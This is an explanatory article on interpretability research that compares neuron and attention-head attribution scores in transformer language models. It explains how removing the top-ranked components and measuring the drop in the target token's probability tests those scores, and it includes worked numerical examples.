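# Testing neuron and component attribution scores by removing the top-ranked components and measuring the effect on the predicted token

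## Neurons, attribution scores and the top-k removal test

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An attribution score estimates how much each internal part of the model contributes to one chosen token, called the target token. After "The capital of France is", for example, a score might rank several hundred thousand small units by their estimated contribution to the probability of "Paris". Researchers have proposed many such scores, which often pick out different units. They usually judge a score with a removal test, in which they remove the few parts with the highest scores, run the model again on the same text, and record how far the probability of the target token falls.

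This test is possible because each component adds its own vector to a shared sum, so an experimenter can remove one and still run the rest.

### How a transformer adds up its prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding (a list of numbers learned in training). Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer contains an attention block, with output A, and a feed-forward block, with output F, so that the stream h changes as follows:

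h(after) = h(before) + A + F

The feed-forward block, also known as an MLP, breaks down further. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output, leaving aside constant bias terms, as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

F = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each term comes from one neuron, meaning one hidden unit of the feed-forward layer together with the vector it adds. The output vector v is part of the trained weights, so it stays the same on every input. The coefficient m is the neuron's activation, which the model computes afresh at every token position. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) worked with GPT2-large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each (about 184,000 in total), and Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 each (about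 352,000). Removing ten neurons from Llama-7B therefore removes about one in 35,000.

How the model arrives at m depends on its design. In GPT-2 a neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by one set of input weights and passes the result through a curve that stays close to zero for negative values, so m is either positive or only slightly negative. Llama and many other recent models have gated layers instead; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted a common variant, SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its coefficient is a product:

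m = Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, then m is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector from the residual stream. The same neuron can therefore add its vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Working out which tokens a gated neuron favours therefore requires the sign of m as well as the direction of v.

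Attention heads are the other common target of removal tests. An attention block runs several heads in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that its output is exactly the sum of the heads' separate contributions. Each head moves information from the residual stream at one token position to the stream at another. A model has far fewer heads than neurons (Llama-7B has 1,024 heads), and each head is much larger than a neuron. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer block down to a single neuron.

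### From a running vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position, h, by the output embedding matrix, which has one row, e_w, for every token w in the vocabulary. The product e_w·h is that token's logit, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the results sum to one.

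A neuron's contribution adds directly to the logits but not to the probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the four logits raises the first token's probability to 0.20 and lowers the last token's to 0.53, even though the last token's logit also rises. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 gives the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the neuron's coefficient doubles, so that it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, the first token's probability reaches 0.64. If the doubled coefficient changes sign, that probability falls almost to zero. A neuron's effect on a token's probability therefore depends on its effect on the logits of all the competing tokens and on what the residual stream already holds.

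Researchers often use the logarithm of the probability, which measures proportional change, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

Researchers can also multiply the output embedding matrix by other vectors of the right length, such as a neuron's output vector v, to see which tokens score highest. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. For a single neuron and a target token w, the product e_w·v is the same for every input, and multiplying it by m gives the neuron's contribution to the token's logit for the input at hand. To test whether the resulting token lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from every layer of two models and asked graduate students to look for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, the students linked 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors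 with matching statistics. One neuron, for instance, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens. The lists evidently carry information, though most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern that the students could name.

Projection also omits layer normalisation, the rescaling that models such as GPT-2 apply to the residual stream before they compute logits. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) counts this omission as a flaw of the method. The same study then measured the effects of components with the normalisation in place and reproduced all its projection results, including those for the ten leading neurons of one layer. This supports using projection for the study's task, which concerned which years are later than others, but does not show that the omission is harmless in every case.

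### The test, step by step

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that has spread through the field since work on "knowledge neurons" in 2022: compute a score, select the top k neurons, and intervene. With Yu and Ananiadou's choices as an example, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose the prompts, and a target token for each. Yu and Ananiadou took trivia questions whose answer is a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They kept those for which the model already placed the correct token among its ten likeliest and ahead of other words of the same kind, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.
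2. Run the model on each prompt and compute the attribution score of every component for the target token.
3. Sort the components by score and take the top k. Here k was ten feed-forward neurons, selected anew for each sentence.
4. Remove them. The simplest way is to set the neuron's coefficient or its weights to zero, so that the term mv drops out of the sum; other kinds of removal put a substitute value in its place.
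5. Run the model again on the same prompt with everything else unchanged.
6. Compare the target token's probability, log-probability and reciprocal rank before and after, and average over the prompts.
7. Repeat the removal with k components picked at random.

The reciprocal rank depends only on the target token's place in the model's ordered list of candidates. It is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is its average over prompts. If the target tokens of three prompts rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58.

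These averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose removal changes the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 0.05 on another. The mean probability rises from 0.30 to 0.325, but the mean log-probability falls from −1.50 to −1.75, because halving the smaller probability changes its logarithm more than the gain on the other prompt does.

Testing a ranking by deletion comes from work on image classifiers. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) generalised an earlier test that flipped single black-and-white pixels. They overwrote small patches of a photograph with random values, starting with the patch an explanation method ranked most relevant, and measured how fast the classifier's score for the image's class fell. On one of their three image collections, a gradient-based ranking did worse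 than a random order.

### Why a plausible score needs a test

In language models too, the most active neurons, those with the largest coefficients, are not necessarily the most important. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the ten neurons with the largest coefficients from GPT2-large, the average probability of the correct token rose from 7.1% to 8.6%, and its MRR and log-probability also improved. In Llama-7B the probability rose from 21.5% to 22.9%, but MRR and log-probability fell slightly, so some prompts gained and others lost. Removing ten neurons can do serious damage if they are the right ones. When the neurons were chosen by the best of the eight scores in the same comparison, Llama-7B's probability for the correct token fell to 9.2%.

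Yu and Ananiadou suggest that highly active neurons may promote tokens that compete with the correct one. Measurements by Geva and colleagues fit this explanation. They studied cases where a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 model moved the eventual prediction into first place, and took the ten neurons in each layer with the largest contributions, measured as coefficient size times vector length. Even in these cases, the neurons' effects on that token's logit ranged from 8.5 down to −4.9, while those of ten randomly chosen neurons stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A large contribution is a sign that a neuron affects the output on this input, but it may well lower the target token's logit.

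*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two rankings of the individual dimensions inside attention heads. The first is based on how much knowing a dimension's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt concerns computer networks. The second is based on how far the correct answer's log-probability falls when that dimension is set to zero. Only the second involves intervening on the model. The two rankings can disagree because an activation may correlate with the topic of a text without influencing what the model predicts next.

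Removing components at random tests whether any removal of the same size would have caused similar damage. When Yu and Ananiadou removed 100 top-ranked feed-forward neurons and 200 top-ranked units inside attention heads, the correct token's probability fell by more than 99% in both models. Removing as many at random changed it by a fraction of one per cent. The control gives less consistent results with larger removals. Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons in seven recent models and measured accuracy on whole tasks. For Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions, removing the top-ranked neurons reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 0.3%, while accuracy after random removal was 69.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, random removal raised accuracy on a Chinese legal benchmark from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered it on a Swiss one from 35.0% to 9.8%. These results do not support their conclusion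 that random suppression leaves performance almost identical to the baseline.

A random control should therefore consist of several draws, with their spread reported. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this for attention heads. For every k up to half of all heads, it compares removing the top-ranked heads with an average over random selections, and gives confidence intervals. Even a careful random control is easy to beat, however, because most neurons contribute almost nothing on a given prompt. Beating it shows only that a score is better than chance. Finding the best score requires comparing the scores with each other.

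### Where a component's importance might lie

The scores differ because their designers define importance differently. On one view, a neuron matters if its own output vector favours the target token. The direct effect measures this by multiplying the component's output by the target token's row of the output embedding matrix. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compute it with the final rescaling of the residual stream held at its actual value, so that the direct effects of all components can be summed.

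A second view also counts a component's influence through later layers. These layers compute their outputs from the residual stream, so a neuron can matter by activating other neurons even if its own vector is unrelated to the target. The total effect is the change in the model's output when an experimenter replaces a component's output and lets all later layers respond. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a head's total effect, measured by replacing its output where the head sits, from its direct effect, measured by replacing that output only at the very end of the model, after every other component has run.

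A component's direct and total effects can differ widely, and either can be larger. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined 45 components behind a Chinchilla model's answers to multiple-choice questions and found that total effect followed direct effect "only somewhat". One head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads, while the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model restore the other 0.3. The distinction may matter less for many single neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared the two effects, treating the final rescaling as the only indirect route, and found no significant difference for randomly selected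 neurons. The exceptions were "entropy neurons", some of which act almost entirely through that rescaling.

A removal test measures total effect, so a score that accurately estimates direct effect can still do poorly on it. A poor result may mean either that the score is inaccurate or that it estimates something other than total effect.

The third view is that neurons should be assessed in groups rather than ranked one at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together make the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them has almost no effect. Removing all six changes the predicted distribution drastically, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 4.99,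 while removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from a model with about 251,000 neurons, where the typical effect of removing one neuron was smaller than the rounding error of the computation and rankings became reproducible only for groups of around 100. If importance belongs to groups in this way, a neuron can be essential to a prediction as part of a set and still show no effect when removed alone.

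## Scores read from a neuron's own output: size, token rank and probability

The attribution scores that need the least computation require a single run of the model. During that run, an experimenter records each neuron's coefficient m and the residual stream x just before the neuron's layer updates it. The output vector v and the output embedding matrix come from the trained weights. Removing neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each, or about 184,000 runs per prompt in GPT2-large. Yu and Ananiadou chose "static" scores because they thought causal interventions and integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients over many runs) would take too much computation to apply to every neuron.

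They compared eight scores, of which the last five depend on the target token w:

- coefficient: |m|
- norm: ||v||
- weighted norm: |m| · ||v||
- inverse rank: 1 / rank(w)
- weighted inverse rank: |m| / rank(w)
- log-probability from the neuron's output alone: log p(w | mv)
- probability increase: p(w | x + mv) − p(w | x)
- log-probability increase: log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x)

Here p(w | y) is the probability of token w after multiplying a vector y by the output embedding matrix and applying softmax. The rank of w is its position when the vocabulary is sorted by the logits computed from the neuron's output.

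### Size alone

The coefficient measures how strongly the current input activates a neuron, but it doesn't account for the length of the neuron's output vector. A neuron with a coefficient of 2 and an output vector of length 1 changes the residual stream less than one with a coefficient of 1 and a vector of length 5. The norm of the output vector is the same for every input, so a ranking by norm selects the same neurons for every prompt, even those that are inactive on it. The weighted norm combines the coefficient and the norm to give the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

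Geva and colleagues used the weighted norm to find the dominant updates in each layer. They defined a neuron's contribution as its share of the layer's total:

share = |m| · ||v|| / (sum of |mⱼ| · ||vⱼ|| over all neurons j in the layer)

The score uses the absolute value of m because GPT-2's activation function can produce negative coefficients, and neurons with negative coefficients sometimes appeared among the ten largest. Over 2,000 text samples, the ten largest updates typically made up around 5% of a layer's total, and more than 10% in some layers. Ten neurons are 0.24% of a layer, so their share was about twenty times that of ten average neurons. The other neurons still typically contributed around 95%, however. The total is also a sum of update lengths, so it overstates how far the residual stream moves. For example, two neurons that add long, exactly opposite vectors each have a large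 share, although together they change nothing.

Geva and colleagues could predict whether a model's current prediction was already its final one from the ten largest updates in a layer. They grouped similar output vectors into clusters and used only the clusters those updates belonged to. In a 16-layer model, a rule that stopped the computation once the prediction was judged final skipped 20% of the layers on average and kept the same prediction in 94.1% of cases. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the layers' full vectors.

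All three size scores are flawed for attribution to a particular token because they are calculated without reference to that token. A neuron that suppresses "Paris" can therefore score as high as one that promotes it. Geva and colleagues used the weighted norm only to select ten neurons in each layer, not to rank neurons for a token.

### From rank to probability

The remaining five scores rely on vocabulary projection, so they are useful only if the tokens that a neuron's output vector favours help predict its effect on the model. Geva and colleagues tested this by setting the coefficients of ten GPT-2 neurons to 3. They picked neurons whose highest-scoring tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from language models, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text,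 rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They also tried ten neurons drawn at random from those whose token lists an automatic toxicity classifier had rated harmless, and the share fell only to 52.7%. The projections evidently help predict a neuron's effect, but how much they help depends heavily on how one interprets them.

Inverse rank is the simplest way to score a neuron for a given token w from its token ranking. The neuron scores 1 if w is its top token, 1/2 if w comes second and 1/1000 if w comes thousandth. This omits the neuron's coefficient, so a barely active neuron can score as high as a very active one. It also omits the margin between tokens, so a neuron scores only 1/2 for its second token even if its top two logits are almost equal. Weighted inverse rank includes the coefficient but still omits the margin.

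The log-probability from the neuron's output alone, log p(w | mv), reflects both the size of that output and the rank it gives token w. It ignores the residual stream x, so it doesn't show whether the other tokens the neuron promotes are serious competitors to w in the current context.

Many researchers use a still simpler quantity, the raw logit e_w·mv. *Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of how neurons respond across languages and tasks, scores each neuron's responsibility for an answer this way. The justification comes from Geva and colleagues, who write the probability after the neuron's update as

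p(w | x + mv) = exp(e_w·x) · exp(e_w·mv) / Z

Both papers call Z, the softmax denominator, a constant. It is constant across tokens, so the raw logit correctly shows which tokens one neuron promotes most. But Z differs from neuron to neuron, and an attribution score has to compare neurons. Geva and colleagues' statement that a positive e_w·mv increases the probability of w is also not true in general. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of Yu and Ananiadou's paper, gives a counterexample. A vector that adds the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, however large that amount is.

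Working out the log-probability increase shows what the raw logit lacks:

log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x) = e_w·mv − log Σₖ p(k | x) · exp(e_k·mv)

The first term on the right is the raw logit. The second term is a kind of average of what the neuron adds to each token k, weighted by the probability k already has. When the additions are small, it is close to an ordinary weighted average. A neuron raises the probability of w if it adds more to w than this average. Tokens that were very unlikely barely affect the average unless the neuron adds a great deal to them.

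Raw logits are exact for comparing two tokens, because the softmax denominator Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Yu and colleagues used differences between logits to study why a 16-layer model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The advantage of "Paris" over "London" came mainly from the last four attention layers, while its advantage over "Bordeaux" came mainly from feed-forward layers.

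### The four-token example, scored

Yu and Ananiadou's example of a four-token vocabulary shows how these scores differ. The starting logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first token is the target.

| Neuron adds | Raw logit for target | Target probability from the output alone | Target probability after the update | Probability increase | Log-probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
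| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −6 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | −0.03 | −3.97 |

The first two neurons have the same effect, although one has twice the raw logit of the other. The two neurons with a raw logit of 6 have very different effects because one adds 4 to each competitor and the other adds 2.

Doubling the coefficient in the first row gives the third row and widens the neuron's margin in favour of the target from 2 to 4. Inverse rank is 1 in both rows, so it does not reflect the change.

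The last row is the third with the sign of the coefficient m reversed. The target now ranks last in the neuron's actual output mv, although it still ranks first in the output vector v. Taking the rank from v and multiplying it by |m| therefore gives this neuron the same score as the most helpful neuron in the table. Probability increase also barely reflects harm to an unlikely target. In this row the target's probability starts at 0.03, so it cannot fall by more than 0.03, but its log-probability falls by almost 4.

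In all four rows the neuron has the same effect on the three competitors' logits, so a second example from Yu and colleagues is needed to show why the residual stream matters. The stream's logits are 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the first token is again the target, with a probability of 0.44. One neuron adds 5, 4, 1 and 1, and another adds 5, 1, 1 and 4. From their outputs alone, both give the target the same raw logit, rank and probability (0.71). When added to the stream, the first neuron raises the target's probability only to 0.73, because it also boosts the one strong competitor, while the second raises it to 0.93.

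Real neurons often favour several unrelated tokens, which makes this kind of dependence common. For a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan that ends "plays the sport of", Yu and Ananiadou's project page lists a neuron in layer 22 whose top three tokens are "Jazz", "jazz" and "basketball". Its inverse rank for "basketball" is 1/3. But "jazz" presumably has little probability after those words, so boosting it would barely lower the probability of "basketball", and the neuron's log-probability increase can still be high.

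The practical benefit of including the context is less clear. In the early version of the work, Yu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences, took the ten highest-scoring neurons in each layer and measured how much their combined output raised the log-probability of the predicted token. Selection by log-probability increase gave an average rise of 1.75, by token rank 1.73, by weighted norm 0.15 and by coefficient 0.05. The first result is nearly circular, because the test measures the same quantity used to select the neurons, but for ten neurons together. The token rank result is more informative, because that score came within 0.02 of the top without using the residual stream. In later removal tests on GPT2-large and Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found that log-probability increase performed best of the eight scores.

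### Why depth affects the two increases differently

Probability increase and log-probability increase use the same information, and within one layer they rank neurons identically, because all the neurons there start from the same x. Their rankings differ across layers. Yu and colleagues explain the difference with a component that changes only the target's logit, by an amount l. If A is the exponential of the target's logit beforehand and B is the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens, the target's new probability is

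p = A·eˡ / (A·eˡ + B)

In early layers, A is usually tiny compared with B. The residual stream at "is" starts as little more than the embedding of "is", which has little connection to "Paris". As l grows, p stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, while log p rises almost linearly.

The figures below come from applying the formula to a target token whose probability starts at about 1 in 10,000. Six components act in turn, each adding 2 to the token's logit.

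| Component | Target probability afterwards | Probability increase | Log-probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| Third | 0.039 | 0.033 | 1.97 |
| Fourth | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.78 |
| Fifth | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Sixth | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

All six components contribute equally to the logit, and the prediction depends on most of them. Probability increase nevertheless gives the fifth component a score about 700 times that of the first. Log-probability increase gives the first four almost equal scores and the last two lower ones. The derivative of the target's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), while the derivative of log p is 1 − p. Probability increase is therefore most sensitive when p is near 0.5, and log-probability increase is most sensitive when p is small.

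Yu and Ananiadou plotted both scores and found similar curves for GPT2-large and Llama-7B. The target usually becomes likely only near the end of the network, so the highest probability-increase scores are mostly in the deepest layers. Geva and colleagues found that in a 24-layer GPT-2 model, the eventual prediction became the top-ranked token and stayed there only from the last layer in 34% of examples, and from one of the last three layers in 58%.

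Log-probability increase gives more credit to earlier layers. When Yu and colleagues averaged the next token's log-probability over 1,000 sentences, it rose steeply through the lower layers of their 16-layer model and slowly through the upper ones. They add that training optimises log-probability, which makes it a natural unit for measuring contributions.

This score has a drawback at early layers, where p(w | x) comes from applying the output embedding matrix to an unfinished residual stream and is not a prediction the model actually makes. The competing tokens that most affect the score are those with the highest probability at that layer, and later layers may rule them out anyway. An early neuron can therefore score highly for favoring w over tokens that would never have competed with it in the final output.

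Yu and colleagues found that, for helpful neurons within one layer, the sum of the individual scores rises roughly in line with the score of their combined output. Across a whole model, however, large positive and negative scores cancel, so a neuron's score is not its share of the prediction. For GPT2-large and questions whose answer is a language, Yu and Ananiadou report that the positive scores of feed-forward neurons add up to 70.1, while the scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to 0.0. Raising a token's probability from 1 in 50,257, an even share of GPT-2's vocabulary, to 1 would take a score of only 10.8. The scores of the hundred highest-scoring neurons add up to 4.2 on these questions, and for each of the six question types their total is higher than the total for all feed-forward neurons.

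### The final normalisation layer

The formulas for p(w | x) and p(w | x + mv) leave out the final layer normalisation, which both GPT-2 (as described in *VISIT*, 2023) and Llama-7B apply before computing logits. The omission mattered less in the early version of the work, because Yu and colleagues used a 16-layer model that, according to Geva and colleagues, applies no layer normalisation after its feed-forward updates. Yu and Ananiadou kept the simpler formulas when they moved to GPT2-large and Llama-7B.

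The normalisation used in Llama multiplies the residual stream by a scaling factor s, which depends on the stream's overall size and on a learned weight for each dimension. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this to split the logits exactly into one term per component:

logits = W(s ⊙ z₁) + W(s ⊙ z₂) + …

Here W is the output embedding matrix, the z terms are the outputs of the components, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension. As long as s keeps the value it had in the original run, contributions to the logits are still additive, and the reasoning behind the scores still holds.

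Normalisation changes the scores because softmax is sensitive to scale. Suppose it halves every logit in the four-token example. The neuron that added 3, 1, 1 and 1 then adds 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The target's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.24 instead of from 0.03 to 0.20, and its log-probability increases by 0.84 instead of 1.81. Rescaling also changes the weight of each competing token, so it can change the neurons' ranking as well as their scores.

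A score can include the normalisation in more than one way. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) applies the model's output normalisation to the residual stream after each layer before projecting it, which recomputes the scale at every layer. When researchers calculate direct effects, they commonly hold the scale at its value from the end of the run instead. Replications may select different neurons from the same model depending on whether they follow Yu and Ananiadou's formulas exactly, recompute the scale or hold it fixed.

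Geva and colleagues compared each GPT-2 output vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens before and after normalising the vector, and found an average overlap of 64.5%, against about 0% for random vectors. They measured overlap as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists, so 64.5% corresponds to 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. That is enough to recognise the same theme without normalising, but it is less reassuring for a score that depends on one token's exact rank, since a move from first to third place cuts the inverse rank by two thirds. They also normalised each output vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream.

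### Query neurons

The main objection to all eight scores is that they measure only direct effects. A projection-based score would rank an early neuron near the bottom if that neuron promotes "Paris" only by activating later neurons.

Yu and Ananiadou accept this. They call the neurons their score finds "value neurons", because these contain information about the answer, and propose a second search for "query neurons", which matter because they activate value neurons. The search relies on the residual stream being a sum. A later neuron's coefficient before the activation function is essentially the inner product of its input weights with the residual stream, so each earlier component contributes its own inner product to it. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a neuron has a contribution score of 5 and a coefficient of 3, of which 2 came from the token embedding and 1 from the first attention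 block, so the embedding receives 3.33 of the score and the attention block 1.67.

Layer normalisation complicates this division because it rescales the stream before it reaches the neuron. Yu and colleagues plotted the inner products with and without normalisation and found an approximately straight line, so a larger raw inner product still generally means a larger coefficient. The division also depends on the activation function. Their 16-layer model used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged, so the division works for any active neuron. In a gated model such as Llama, a feed-forward coefficient is the product of two terms and cannot be divided as simply.

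In the later work, Yu and Ananiadou searched for query neurons behind the value neurons in attention heads. These are the individual units of a head, and each adds a vector to the residual stream much as a feed-forward neuron does. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use log-probability increase to find the value neurons in the deep attention layers.
2. Calculate the inner product between these and each feed-forward neuron in the shallow layers.
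3. Remove the 1,000 shallow neurons with the highest results, chosen separately for each sentence.

Removing the 1,000 neurons lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token by 92% and its probability by 95% in GPT2-large, and by 87% and 95% in Llama-7B. These neurons make up about 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT2-large and 0.3% of those in Llama-7B.

The Tim Duncan prompt illustrates the proposed chain. The tokeniser splits the name into "Tim", "Dun" and "can". At "can", a neuron in layer 5 becomes active and helps to activate a unit in a layer-15 attention head. This unit's top tokens are variants of "basketball", and it helps to activate the "Jazz" and "basketball" neuron in layer 22. The layer-5 neuron is also related to basketball, but for most query neurons such a connection appears only after an attention head has transformed their output. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism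 in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar sequence for sums, in which attention layers convert the features of shallow neurons into a readable form and move them to the last position, where deep neurons raise the probability of the answer. The lower of these deep neurons also activate the upper ones. A single neuron can therefore be both a value neuron and a query neuron, and removing it eliminates both contributions.

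The word "shallow" describes GPT2-large better than Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou ranked layers by their inner products with the attention value neurons. In GPT2-large, the first feed-forward layer ranked highest for all six types of question. In Llama-7B, the highest-ranked layer was always a feed-forward layer between 14 and 24, out of 32.

The removal results leave little doubt that the query neurons affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons do so in the proposed way. Removing 1,000 neurons from the early part of a model changes the input to every later layer, so the answer could get worse because of general damage to the model. A more direct test would check whether removing the query neurons lowers the value neurons' coefficients, and whether restoring those coefficients recovers the answer.

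An inner product can also miss much of an early neuron's influence on attention. A head's output depends on the content it copies from each position and on its attention weights, which determine how much it copies from each. On the prompt "The capital of France is", Yu and colleagues removed one earlier vector at a time from the residual stream above "France" and measured the change in how strongly the last attention layer favoured "Paris" over "London". Almost every earlier vector made a difference when they recalculated the attention weights after each removal, but when they held the weights fixed, the original embedding of "France" mattered far more than any other vector. The intermediate layers therefore seem to have acted largely through the attention weights on this prompt, and an inner product that concerns only the copied content would not detect that.

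The search also starts from neurons that help the answer, so its inner products would miss the contribution an earlier component makes by weakening neurons that harm it. Yu and colleagues found that, in the 16-layer model, attention layers tended to strengthen the helpful neurons of later feed-forward layers, while feed-forward layers tended to weaken or reverse the harmful ones. Because one search measures changes in log-probability and the other measures inner products, their scores cannot be combined into a single ranking of query and value neurons. Gradient-based scores avoid this problem by estimating a neuron's influence along all routes in one number.

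## Scores that estimate a neuron's effect through the rest of the network

A removal test measures total effect, so the most direct score for a neuron is how much removing it alone lowers the target token's log-probability.

Exact scoring is difficult for neurons because each one needs its own rerun of the model. Llama-7B would take 352,256 reruns per prompt. For the 3,141 prompts that Yu and Ananiadou used with this model, that would be about 1.1 billion runs, or 128 days at a hundred runs per second. Scoring each neuron separately at every token position would take even more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B. Exact scoring is realistic for attention heads, which are far fewer. For neurons, researchers usually use gradients to estimate the effect of removal.

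### Activation times gradient

A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the target's probability, would change if some internal value changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes gradients by working backward from the output. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, show how to turn the gradient into an estimate of removal. Let P(u) be the target's probability when a neuron's coefficient is u, and let m be the coefficient's actual value. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the curve from m as a straight line:

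P(u) ≈ P(m) + P′(m) × (u − m)

Setting u to zero and rearranging gives

P(m) − P(0) ≈ m × P′(m)

The left side is the exact effect of removing the neuron, and the right side is its activation times its gradient. Computing the right side for all neurons together takes only one forward and one backward pass. The same derivation works for log-probabilities and logits.

Both factors matter because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the coefficient determines how large a change removal makes. Removing a neuron whose coefficient is almost zero makes almost no change, even if its gradient is steep. Shilov and colleagues found that the product of the two picked out more useful neurons than either factor alone.

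Yamamoto and colleagues used the score, with some extra filtering, to look for neurons that support cultural knowledge. Suppressing the selected neurons, less than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left performance on general language benchmarks largely unaffected. Onami and colleagues chose the same score for models with 4 to 20 billion parameters because methods that need several backward passes per example required too much compute.

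### How the gradient relates to vocabulary projection

A neuron adds the vector mv to the residual stream. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the stream just after the neuron's layer, the activation-times-gradient score is

m v·g

The raw logit score, m v·e_w, uses the target's output embedding e_w in place of g. The two scores therefore differ only in the direction along which they measure the neuron's output.

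For a neuron in the last layer, g has a simple formula. Leaving normalisation aside, only the output embedding matrix and softmax come after the neuron, so the gradient of log p(w) is

g = e_w − Σₖ p(k) e_k

The sum is the average output embedding, weighted by the model's final probabilities. The score is therefore what the neuron adds to the target's logit, minus the weighted average of what it adds to every token's logit.

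In the four-token example, suppose that everything in the final residual stream except one neuron gives logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the neuron adds 3, 1, 1 and 1. With the neuron included, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53. The average of the neuron's additions, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.39, so its score for the first token is 3 − 1.39 = 1.61. The exact increase in that token's log-probability is 1.81.

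The estimate is too low because it uses the gradient with the neuron present. The neuron has already raised the target's probability, so the log-probability is less sensitive to further changes. Using the gradient with the neuron absent would give 1.94, which is too high.

In the last layer, activation times gradient is close to a linear version of the log-probability increase, and the two nearly agree when the neuron's additions are small. But the gradient weights the competing tokens by the model's output probabilities, while the log-probability increase uses probabilities read from the stream before the neuron's layer, which leave out the effect of the other neurons in that layer.

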